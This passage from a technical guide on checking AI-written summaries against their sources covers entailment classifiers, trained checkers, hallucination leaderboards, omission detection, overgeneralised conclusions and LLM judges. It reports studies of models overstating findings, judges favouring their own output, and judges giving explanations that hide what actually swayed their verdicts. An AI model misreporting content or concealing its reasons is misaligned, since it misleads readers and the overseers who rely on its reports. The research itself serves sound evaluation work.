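The sentence about suspending the limit follows from passages A and B together, because A exempts maintenance mode and B explains how to enter it. Neither passage alone entails the sentence, and taking the highest score never combines them. The last sentence needs a calculation, since one reading every 50 ms makes 20 readings a second, and a small classifier may not do the arithmetic. Tables cause a similar problem, because a row that reads "V-12, 200, 8" can't be interpreted without the column headings. If the document is split between the headings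 and the row, no passage supports a claim about valve V-12.

Averaging can also hide a real error. If the two hard sentences had been easy ones scoring 0.96 each, the description would have averaged 0.74 and passed with the invented alarm still in it. Using the lowest sentence score instead would catch the error, but it would also fail accurate descriptions more often.

Faujdar and Kadvani measured both choices on HaluEval's summaries. Their basic setup gave an entailment classifier only the first 800 characters of each source, although the median source had 3,458. It separated unfaithful summaries from faithful ones barely better than chance, scoring 0.567 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then split the whole source into 800-character chunks and applied the same classifier as SummaC does. The score rose to 0.683 when they averaged over sentences and to 0.633 when they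 took the minimum, but this required about twenty times as many classifier calls.

Giving the classifier more text at once worked only up to a point. The result was 0.629 with 1,600 characters but fell to 0.577 with 3,200, which was more than the classifier was set up to handle. These figures may understate how well the method works, because HaluEval counts some unfaithful summaries as faithful, as the previous section explained. Still, when an entailment classifier gives a poor result, the first thing to check is how much of the source it read.

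### Splitting a long source

Where a long document is split also matters. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, combined eight human-labelled collections of long documents into a test set called LongFormFact. They compared GPT-4o with MiniCheck, the small trained checker from the previous section. Each checker judged every summary sentence against each part of the source. Documents with natural divisions, such as the sections of a paper or the separate articles in a group, were split at those divisions. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, averaged over the eight collections.

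| What the checker read, and how its verdicts were combined | MiniCheck | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The whole source at once | – | 64.1 |
| Fixed-size chunks, highest score | 59.6 | – |
| Natural parts, highest score | 63.3 | 63.3 |
| Natural parts, average score | 58.1 | 59.9 |
| Natural parts, lowest score | 56.5 | 57.8 |

Taking a claim's lowest score across the parts of the source works badly because it requires every part to support every claim, even though section 7, for example, doesn't support a sentence about section 3. MiniCheck scored 3.7 points higher with natural parts than with fixed-size chunks, perhaps because fixed-size chunks can separate a statement from its exception. For a specification, the obvious parts are the numbered clauses.

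DiverseSumm, whose summaries each cover about ten news articles, was an exception. MiniCheck scored 55.2% on it with fixed-size chunks and 49.3% with one article at a time. GPT-4o also did better on DiverseSumm when given all the articles together. Sentences that draw on two articles would produce this pattern, for the same reason that the key-switch sentence fails in the example above.

When a checker reads the whole source at once, the order of the parts can affect its accuracy. Wan and colleagues rearranged the parts of the source and found that GPT-4o's accuracy changed by up to 7.8 points, even though the articles in that collection had no meaningful order. They recommend checking a claim against each part separately and taking the highest score, because the order then makes no difference. For technical documents, it makes sense to add a second pass in which the checker reads the whole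 source, or several related clauses together, for every claim that no single part supports. The checker can then find support that is spread across two passages, and order can affect only the claims that need the second pass.

None of these settings was good in absolute terms, since 64% is not far above the 50% that guessing would achieve. The labels may be part of the problem, because where the original raters had used a scale, the researchers counted a summary as faithful only if it had the top rating. The checkers and the models that wrote the summaries are also old by now.

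The same study found that summaries by models of that generation were often less faithful to the middle of a long input than to its beginning or end. An evaluator who can check only a sample of claims should include some about the middle of the document.

### What trained checkers add

General entailment classifiers were trained on short sentence pairs, and there were few human-labelled examples of model-written errors to train on instead. MiniCheck (2024) addressed this shortage by using a large model to write training examples. The resulting small checker scored within a point of GPT-4o on LongFormFact. But MiniCheck returns only a verdict, so anyone who wants to know why it flagged a claim has to search the source again.

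Si and colleagues built FaithLens, a checker with 8 billion parameters based on Llama 3.1, which writes an explanation with each verdict. They had a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write a verdict and an explanation for each of about 52,000 public training examples. They discarded an example if the verdict was wrong, if the explanation did not raise the probability that a small model assigned to the correct label, or if the example did little to help the small model with other kinds of cases. About 28,000 examples remained.

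A second stage of training rewarded FaithLens for correct verdicts and for useful explanations. To test an explanation, the researchers showed it to a copy of Llama 3.1 not trained for this task, together with the source and the claim. FaithLens earned the explanation reward if the copy then reached the right verdict.

The table compares the checkers on 12 test sets, from which Seo and colleagues had removed wrong and ambiguous labels. The score is macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for faithful claims and another for unfaithful claims, then averages the two. HoVer is the test set whose claims need several steps of reasoning.

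| Checker | Average over 12 test sets | HoVer | Cost of 1,200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (355 million parameters) | 75.6 | 73.3 | – |
| MiniCheck (7 billion) | 80.7 | 74.9 | – |
| FaithLens (8 billion) | 86.4 | 82.9 | $0.10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | 82.6 | $11.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 82.9 | $15.30 |

FaithLens matched GPT-5.2, a leading model when the study came out, at less than a hundredth of the cost. Its lead over MiniCheck was 8.0 points on HoVer, compared with 5.7 on average, which suggests that the gains extend to claims that need evidence from more than one passage. At that price, an evaluator could check every claim in a large collection of descriptions with FaithLens and leave the doubtful ones to a stronger model or a person.

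The evidence for the explanations is weaker. GPT-4.1 gave them an average rating of 90.4 out of 100, but rated only explanations of correct verdicts. An explanation of a wrong verdict may be just as fluent and could mislead a reviewer. When people compared explanations on 120 examples, they found FaithLens's more helpful than GPT-4o's in 43% of cases, less helpful in 13%, and tied in the rest. FaithLens also gives only two labels, faithful or not, so someone still has to separate contradicted claims from unsupported ones.

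### Current models against human writers

Liu and colleagues compared summaries by people with summaries by five models in use in spring 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The sources were Chinese web novels, research papers, groups of news articles, recorded research talks and EU laws in 24 languages. For each of 1,820 sources, three raters saw the six summaries in random order, without knowing that a person had written one of them. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities and then ranked all six.

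The raters preferred the human summary to each model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on both faithfulness and informativeness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human writers on coherence. A reader who judges summaries by their coherence could therefore prefer the less faithful one.

The published human summaries might have been in the models' training data, which could have helped the models imitate them. To rule this out, the researchers paid people to write 120 new summaries without any AI tool. With these summaries, the humans' lead over the models in faithfulness and informativeness grew on all five datasets.

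The researchers also ran FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and FaStFact on the full collections, about 11,500 sources in all. In one version, the checker could use only the source. The table gives the share of claims judged supported in that version, averaged over the four methods.

| Dataset | Human summaries | Average of the five models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese novels (CNNSum) | 0.843 | 0.780 | +0.063 |
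| Science news (SciNews) | 0.689 | 0.741 | −0.052 |
| Groups of news articles (DiverseSumm) | 0.816 | 0.751 | +0.065 |
| Research talks (VISTA) | 0.798 | 0.734 | +0.064 |
| EU laws (EurLexSum) | 0.850 | 0.787 | +0.063 |

SciNews is the only dataset on which the models scored higher than the human writers. It pairs research papers with news stories for the general public, and the writers often explained the science with background that was not in the paper. When the checker could also search the web, it found support for much of this background, and the human score on SciNews rose to about the level of the other datasets.

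Ranking two stories by how many of their claims come from the paper can reverse their order by accuracy. In an invented example, a journalist and a model each write a story with ten claims. The journalist's has seven claims from the paper, two that are accurate background and one that is wrong. The model's has eight from the paper and two that are wrong, so it ranks higher despite having more errors.

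| Evidence the checker may use | Journalist | Model |
|---|---|---|
| The paper only | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| The paper and the web | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The source-only check is the one that measures faithfulness. Liu and colleagues consider it unfair to human writers. Their objection is reasonable for science news, because their instructions for the SciNews dataset invited explanations of technical terms. But the source-only check is still the right one for a description of a specification. By that standard, the models' texts on SciNews were more faithful than the human writers'.

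The human raters, however, scored the human summaries 0.37 points higher on faithfulness than the models' summaries in a sample of 24 SciNews sources. They probably gave credit for accurate background, the labelling mistake described in the previous section.

These supported shares can't be converted directly into error rates, because some of the failures may be false alarms. GPT-5.4 split the text into claims and judged them for all four methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between four independent checks. GPT-5.4 was also one of the five models tested, and judge models can favour their own writing. Here, that bias would have narrowed the human lead.

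### The Vectara leaderboard

Vectara, which sells software for detecting hallucinations, publishes a ranking of models by how often their summaries contain hallucinations. The current version, launched in late 2025, uses more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine, finance and technology. About half are complex texts, one of which comes from the reference manual of an electronic device. Vectara instructs each model to use only the article, infer nothing, and keep the summary under 20% of the original length.

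A classifier called HHEM then gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The hallucination rate is the share of a model's summaries that count as hallucinated, leaving out articles it refused to summarise. Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarised, because a model could lower its hallucination rate by refusing the hard ones.

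| Model | Hallucination rate at launch |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% (the lowest) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok-4, DeepSeek-R1 | Over 10% each |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% |

Newer models have since replaced most of these. Surprisingly, a small, cheap model beat several of the strongest models of the time. Error rates were higher for long or complex articles, so a model's overall rate probably understates its error rate on a long specification.

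All of these rates depend on one classifier, HHEM. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom worked at Vectara, tested its public version, HHEM-2.1-Open. On whole summaries, its balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% on summaries by older models to 52.6% on FaithBench. FaithBench is an unfair test of HHEM because FaithBench's makers used HHEM as one of the detectors for picking hard cases. The leaderboard uses a commercial version of HHEM, which may be better, so these figures do not apply directly to the leaderboard.

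A classifier's mistakes would not change the ranking if they fell equally on all models, but they may depend on how a model writes. Suppose two models each produce unfaithful summaries 4% of the time, and the classifier catches 70% of those. If it wrongly flags 2% of the first model's faithful summaries, that model's published rate is 0.04 × 0.70 + 0.96 × 0.02, or 4.7%. If the second model paraphrases more freely and the classifier wrongly flags 10% of its faithful summaries, its published rate is 12.4%, and the difference comes entirely from the classifier. It is unknown whether anything like this explains the real ranking. To find out, people would have to label a sample of summaries from each model.

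Summary length also affects the failure rate, because one error is enough to fail a summary. If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a summary with 10 claims fails 9.6% of the time and one with 20 claims fails 18.2%. Rates are therefore comparable only between models whose summaries are about equally long. Vectara reports the average length of each model's summaries.

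To get more reliable scores, Tamber and colleagues built a second ranking using a method called FaithJudge. It shows the judge model other summaries of the same article, with errors marked by people, before the judge assesses a new one. On FaithBench, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84%, compared with 68.8% for the best method without such examples. It caught 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 consistent ones. The method works only for documents that already have labelled summaries, so it suits a fixed benchmark or a specification that many models will describe, but not a new document.

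## Finding omissions and overstated conclusions

The supported share can't reveal an omission because, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), an omission leaves no text to inspect. Suppose a laboratory tests the valve and reports:

> At 20 °C, the valve closed within 200 ms in all 50 trials. At −10 °C, it took longer than 200 ms in 3 of 10 trials. The laboratory ran every trial at 9 bar, using a valve from the March batch.

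A model describes the report to an engineer who is choosing a valve for an outdoor pipeline in a cold climate:

> The laboratory ran every trial at 9 bar, using a valve from the March batch. At 20 °C, the valve closed within 200 ms in all 50 trials.

The report supports all three claims, so the description scores 3/3, but the engineer may still order a valve that is too slow in winter. A summary of a safety case can mislead in the same way if it omits an assumption, and so can an agent's note on a pull request (a proposed code change) if it understates how much of the code changed.

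### Starting from the facts the reader needs

To find omissions, the evaluator runs the check in reverse, from the artefact to the description:

1. Write down who the reader is and what they will use the description for.
2. List the facts in the artefact that this reader needs, before looking at the description.
3. Give each fact a weight.
4. Check whether the description conveys each fact.

The score is the weighted share of the list that the description conveys:

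coverage = total weight of the facts conveyed / total weight of the facts listed

| Fact the engineer needs | Weight | Conveyed? |
|---|---|---|
| At 20 °C, the valve closed within 200 ms in all 50 trials | 3 | Yes |
| At −10 °C, it took longer than 200 ms in 3 of 10 trials | 3 | No |
| The test pressure was 9 bar | 2 | Yes |
| The valve came from the March batch | 1 | Yes |

Coverage is 6/9, or 0.67. When the list is long, coverage can be high despite a serious omission. If the list had 20 more facts of weight 1 and the description conveyed them all, coverage would rise to 26/29, or 0.90, with the cold-weather result still missing. The evaluator should therefore mark some facts as critical and fail any description that omits one, whatever its coverage.

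### Asking both texts the same questions

The evaluator can also turn each fact on the list into a question and have a person or a model answer it twice, once from the artefact alone and once from the description alone.

| Question | Answer from the report | Answer from the description |
|---|---|---|
| How often did the valve close within 200 ms at 20 °C? | In all 50 trials | In all 50 trials |
| How often did it do so at −10 °C? | In 7 of 10 trials | No answer |
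| What was the test pressure? | 9 bar | 9 bar |

If the description doesn't answer a question, that points to an omission, and if its answer differs from the artefact's, that points to a false claim. If the description had been "The valve always closes within 200 ms", the answer to the second question would have been "always", which exposes the overstatement. The questions have to come from the artefact. Wang and colleagues generated theirs from the summary, so they could test the claims it made but not find what it left out.

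*DischargeSim* (2025) applies the idea to the summaries that patients receive when they leave hospital, and scores each summary by how well someone can answer an exam using it. Exam answers were 83.4% correct with summaries by GPT-5-mini, and 63–64% correct with summaries by two much smaller models. Summaries by a different model, Llama 3.1 70B, had the highest word overlap. The raw exam score includes lucky guesses and prior knowledge, so the evaluator should allow "not stated" as an answer and also give the exam without a summary.

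### How many omissions a fact list catches

A simpler approach is to give a judge model both texts and ask whether anything is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on medical notes like those that software drafts from recorded consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes, each pair identical except for one planted error. In 298 pairs the flawed note lacked a known fact, and in the other 202 it had an added or altered detail. They measured how often a judge model scored the flawed note below the sound one, where chance would give 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the result was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered details and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Rewording the instructions and taking votes did not make the judges usable on single notes.

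Detection improved when the checker first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. *One note in three* (2026), a companion audit of three commercial products, describes a version that flags a note if any critical fact is missing. That version caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the sound ones. A second version, which did all the work in a single prompt, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both missed most of the notes with omissions. They failed when the note stated the same fact elsewhere, although some of those cases are arguably not omissions, since a careful reader could still find the fact.

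Even checking whether a summary includes a single named fact is hard for small models. Karkehabadi and colleagues made 80 pairs of meeting summaries that differed only in whether one fact was present. The best of the eight existing methods they compared, a classifier that judged whether the summary entailed the fact, scored 0.640, where 0.5 is chance.

Fact lists have also shown that models leave out more than they invent. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) compared 12 models' summaries of 100 US civil rights lawsuits with summaries by legal experts, using an expert-designed checklist of 26 items such as the filing date, the parties and any settlement. A matching value earned full credit, and a value that was either more or less complete than the expert's earned half. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 66.6% for how much of its checklist content matched the experts' and 55.3% for how much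 of the experts' content it covered, even though its prompt included the checklist. When models instead filled in the checklist by reading the case documents one chunk at a time, coverage was on average 28 points higher than in the top models' summaries. The models could find much of the information that they left out of their summaries.

A fixed checklist also has gaps. Dou and colleagues found that 78% of the expert summaries contained facts outside the 26 items, about seven each, so they scored those facts separately. An evaluator who uses a standard list should also read each artefact for anything important the list doesn't cover.

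The list should come from the artefact, because a summary written by a person may also be wrong. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common kind in the first collection.

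### Conclusions that grow in the retelling

An overstated claim makes the artefact's conclusion broader, more permanent or more certain.

| What changes | In the artefact | In the description |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The valve closed within 200 ms at 20 °C | The valve closed within 200 ms |
| Tense | The valve closed within 200 ms in 50 trials | The valve closes within 200 ms |
| Certainty | Cold oil may have slowed the valve | Cold oil slowed the valve |

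Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for such changes in 4,900 model summaries of scientific papers. The summaries covered 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from general science journals, and 100 full medical articles. The ten models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek.

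Two experts coded a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without a number ("parental warmth is protective"), put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. A third coder, who did not know where the texts came from, checked 100 of them and agreed well, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.95.

Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the models' summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts. The table gives the share of texts with a broad conclusion for the 100 medical abstracts and four of the newer models.

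| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made most of them worse, roughly doubling the odds of a broad conclusion. For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with those written by medical experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries.

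The overall pattern is clear, but the results for individual models are less so. Peters and Chin-Yee count six of the ten models as drawing significantly broader conclusions than the abstracts, but the result for ChatGPT-4.5 (p = 0.047) misses the stricter threshold of 0.025 that they had set for multiple comparisons. They report no significant difference for any Claude model, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew broad conclusions from 40% of the medical abstracts, twice the rate in the originals, so the study does not show that it was faithful.

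### Overstatement by newer models

There appears to be no exact replication on 2026 models. The nearest study, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), tested seven systems that search for sources and write long reports. For each main conclusion, one model-based step gathered supporting evidence from the documents the report cited, and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted the conclusion. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5. A conclusion with real support could still score badly, for example if it turned a result from one experiment into a general rule.

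On the largest of four question sets, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates are rough, because a human annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions the judge had flagged. They also come from reports on many documents, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2025 figures.

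One cause was that the systems had hardly read their sources. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% of the pages it cited and relied on search results for the rest. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave it the full documents and told it to match the strength of its conclusions to the evidence, its rate of overstatement fell from 61% to 25%. Making only one of these changes helped much less. The earlier finding that asking for accuracy backfires may therefore apply only to vague requests, or only to older models.

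Certainty also tends to rise when models reword single sentences. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase or rewrite scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. In one case, a report listed lung disease as a possible explanation for an X-ray finding, and the paraphrase stated it as the cause. Repeated paraphrasing made this worse in the radiology reports. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. GPT-5.4-mini judged whether the certainty had changed. It matched the average human view better than a typical annotator did, but the annotators agreed poorly with one another (0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so a single judgement about certainty is weak evidence.

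Some recent models make the opposite error and understate claims. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked 12 models to revise paragraphs from published papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the claims and retracted 7.9%, compared with 12% and 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. Checks against the full papers showed that most of the retractions corrected overstatements, while most of the added qualifications were redundant. When asked only to polish the text, no model added unsupported qualifications. Even a justified correction is unfaithful if it replaces the artefact's own conclusion, so evaluators should record whether each change strengthens or weakens a claim.

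### Which omissions count as errors

Like an omission, a conclusion broader than the original's may be an error only for some readers. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects to Peters and Chin-Yee's study on the grounds that abstracts are deliberately cautious, while people read summaries partly to learn what the results mean, so a broader conclusion may be a reasonable inference. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified. They hold that someone who asks only for a summary should get one with the same scope as the original.

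Their own examples support both sides. In one, DeepSeek wrote that weight-loss surgery "is associated" with fewer cancers where the abstract had "was associated", which would mislead few readers. In another, Llama 3.3 called the drug dulaglutide effective and safe for young people with type 2 diabetes. The original found only that two specific doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. A doctor might prescribe differently after reading the second summary. Whether an error could change a decision is a better test of how much it matters than the wording alone. The same test works for omissions. Leaving out a batch number matters little to an engineer choosing a valve, but it is critical to an inspector tracing a defect.

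Evaluators have to decide what the descriptions are for before they see any, or they could excuse an omission by changing the intended reader. Dou and colleagues did this with their legal checklist. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) sets out separate categories of key facts for each type of document, such as official statements for news and recommendations for government reports.

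Past practice can also show what readers need. In *OmitEHR*, Lin and Welch (2026) trained a model on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common, to learn which sentences of a patient's record they usually included. The model then flagged important sentences that a new summary did not cover. In a blinded review of 25 hospital admissions, at least one of two clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a method that relied on language models throughout. However, the model would treat a fact as unimportant if clinicians habitually left it out.

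Importance weights also need written rules. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of medical facts without a rubric, the models barely agreed (kappa 0.18). With a rubric, kappa was 0.66, but that test used a different pair of models and a different set of facts.

In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) chose three audiences in advance for summaries of clinical trials: healthcare providers, patients, and the payers who decide which treatments to cover. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised 200 trials for each audience, producing 1,800 summaries. The scoring scheme has six dimensions, each marked from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful).

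| Dimension | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Correct numerical results |
| Outcome coverage | The main outcomes, with no important omission |
| Risk and safety | Side effects in proportion |
| Statistical integrity | Correct statements of significance and uncertainty |
| Unsupported claims | Nothing that goes beyond the trial data |
| Selective reporting | A balance of good and bad results |

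Unsupported claims had the lowest average, 1.55, so at least 45% of the summaries scored must have received the lowest mark. Factual accuracy came next at 2.29. Selective reporting averaged 2.71, and Williams concludes that the models tended to present results favourably. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a score so close to the maximum, since at least 71% of the summaries must have received full marks.

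An entailment classifier scored all 1,800 summaries, but its scores had almost no correlation (−0.06) with the human marks for unsupported claims. A likely reason is that it gave low scores to nearly everything, with averages of 0.16 to 0.25 out of 1 for the three models, which left little room to separate good summaries from bad ones. Williams suggests that a plausible claim can score well because it doesn't contradict the record. That seems less likely, because a working entailment classifier should give a low score to any claim the record doesn't establish.

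The human scores are also weak evidence. Only one annotator scored the summaries, and only 51 of them, so agreement between annotators can't be measured. If that annotator was strict about what counts as support, that could explain much of the low score for unsupported claims.

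## Using a language model as the judge

A judge model is a general language model that an evaluator asks in ordinary words to decide whether a claim is faithful. It needs no special training, and it can do arithmetic and combine information from several passages, which many small entailment classifiers fail to do. But its verdict depends on the prompt as well as the claim, so the evaluator has to test the model and the prompt together.

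### Designing the prompt

Suppose a specification requires a valve to close when pressure exceeds 8 bar, except during maintenance, and the exception is on a different page from the requirement. A model's summary makes ten claims, one of which is that the valve must close *whenever* pressure exceeds 8 bar. That claim is wrong because it omits the exception. Five choices in the judge's prompt affect whether the judge catches the error.

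| Choice | Could let the error pass | More likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | The whole summary, with nine correct claims around the wrong one | This claim alone |
| Question | "Confirm that this is accurate" | "Does the specification support this claim?" |
| Error types | No list | A list that includes dropped exceptions |
| Order | Verdict first, then reasons | Relevant passages first, then the verdict |
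| Access | Only the clause about pressure | The whole specification |

As with trained classifiers, judging one claim at a time helps some judge models but not others. Tamber and colleagues also tested six judge models on the summaries from the same four test sets, using three prompts. One prompt listed a summary's claims and asked about each. The other two asked about the whole summary, and one of them told the judge to reason step by step. The table gives average balanced accuracy in per cent.

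| Judge | Claim by claim | Whole summary | Whole summary, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.4 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.3 | 74.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.8 | 67.4 | 75.3 |
| o3-mini | 72.1 | 75.0 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 76.6 | 77.4 |

Llama 3.1 8B scored about nine points higher when given separate claims, while GPT-4o and o3-mini scored higher when given whole summaries. The prompts also differed in other ways, so splitting the summaries into claims may not be the only cause. On a test set of meeting summaries, Qwen 2.5 72B scored 68.8% with one whole-summary prompt and 83.4% with the other.

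A list of error types can help the judge catch mistakes it would otherwise miss, but asking it to name the type is less reliable than asking for a pass or fail. In one test of FaithJudge, the judge had to label each summary "consistent", "benign" or "unwanted". It labelled only 10 of 84 benign summaries correctly and labelled 51 "consistent".

Asking a judge for evidence before its verdict can change the verdict. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports that a Qwen3.5 judge's verdict changed in 24 of 300 conversations when the judge was rerun with a prompt that required evidence and reasoning first. The changes had no dominant direction. The new prompt also changed the output format, so the order may not explain all 24 changes.

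As with split-and-verify, no wording can make up for a passage that the judge never receives.

### Sensitivity to wording

Judges can change their verdicts when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges on 880 items. Each judge saw each item twice with each of two wordings, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Repeating each wording let the researchers subtract the judge's ordinary randomness from the effect of the rewording.

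Rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 percentage points when the judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on facts, by 18.1 points when they rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, and by 3.4 to 4.5 points when they chose between two texts. Once the researchers allowed for similarities between models from the same company, the drops for choices between two texts were not clearly above their two-point threshold for practical importance.

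These results favour a yes-or-no question about a claim over a rating of the whole text. The rating scale explains only part of the instability, because coherence remained the least stable task even when the researchers reduced the ratings to two levels. Wording probably matters more when the question is vague. However, the factual items tested whether claims were true of the world, not whether they were faithful to a source, and nobody independently confirmed that each pair of wordings required the same judgement.

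Taking a majority vote over repeated trials does not remove the effect of prompt wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes a small test with two judges, ten questions and 20 trials per prompt, in which rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict on several questions. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) reports that a reworded prompt moved about 30% of scores by one point but left overall agreement with people largely stable. These results can both hold if changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average. In that case, wording matters more to an engineer acting on a single flag than to someone comparing averages.

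### Preference for a model's own writing

A judge may be too lenient with text it wrote. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge one another's outputs and their own. They used criteria that a program could verify, such as whether a text contained no commas or whether code passed a test. For each judge, they measured how often it wrongly passed a failed output, and divided the rate for its own outputs by the rate for unrelated models' outputs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

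On coding problems, the ratio was significantly above 1 for eight of the 12 judges. It was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its ratio is high partly because it rarely passed other models' failures. A model that misunderstood a problem when writing the code may misunderstand it again when judging, so the cause may not be favouritism. On the simpler writing instructions, only two judges had a ratio significantly above 1.

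The evidence that judges favour their own output is weaker when they judge faithfulness. In a comparison of three judges by Tamber and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash counted slightly more hallucinated responses by itself than by o3-mini (31 against 29), while the other two judges ranked Gemini first. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, also found no strong self-preference among its judges. Using a judge from a different family than the model that wrote the descriptions is still an easy precaution.

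A panel of judges is another option, but it does not always help. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models reduced self-preference but did not remove it. In FaithJudge, a vote of four models had a balanced accuracy of 80.2%, lower than the 84.0% for o3-mini alone.

### Verdicts justified after the fact

A judge's explanation can sound convincing even when something else caused the verdict. In May 2026, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple tested this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* by changing the labels on summaries while leaving the text alone. In most of their experiments, one model wrote two paraphrases with the same content, so neither deserved to win. The researchers labelled one as the work of a language model and the other as the work of older software, swapped the labels, and later revealed the original ones.

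Five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judged the pairs under three prompts. The plain prompt asked for a verdict and a short explanation. The second told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The third, called Proof-Before-Preference, had three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each criterion and quotes the text that supports them, without giving a verdict.
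2. The notes are then fixed, and the judge scores each summary from the notes alone.
3. The scores determine the verdict.

| Result | Plain prompt | List of criteria | Evidence fixed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised equivalent summaries as a tie | About 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Changed the verdict after the labels were corrected | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift towards a summary padded with redundant text | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |

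With the first two prompts, the judges usually changed their verdicts after the correction, even though it gave them no new information about the content. The list of criteria even made them more easily swayed by padding, perhaps because extra length looked like completeness. A list for judging faithfulness should therefore name errors, such as a wrong number or a missing condition, and leave out general qualities such as fluency.

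Fixing the evidence first clearly helped, but the study reports no confidence intervals, and its task was to choose the better summary, not to check a claim. A result with the plain prompt also complicates the explanation, because true labels moved verdicts towards the summary they favoured but swapped labels did not.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) adds evidence from larger models, including GPT-4o. When the prompt included hints about a text's source, date or social context, the judges' verdicts shifted, but their explanations almost never mentioned the hints. Before running a judge, an evaluator should remove from the prompt the name of the model that wrote the description and any remark that someone has already approved it.

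### Agreement with experts

Even without misleading hints, a judge may struggle with fine distinctions. In April 2026, the research institute RAND published a benchmark of claims about its own technical policy reports, described in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026). A model drafted the claims, and experts then had to correct them substantially. The tested systems had to put each claim into one of six truthfulness categories, and got 48% to 54% right.

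More detail is available in Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *The Mirage of Grounded AI*, but ChatGPT wrote that summary of the report, so its details are less certain than RAND's own figures. It describes 240 claims from 14 reports. The six categories were explicitly true, true by inference, partly true, a matter of divergent positions, contradicted, and unsupported. It gives these results for the three systems:

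| System | What the model reads | Correct category |
|---|---|---|
| Standard retrieval (RAG) | Passages found by a search | 48% |
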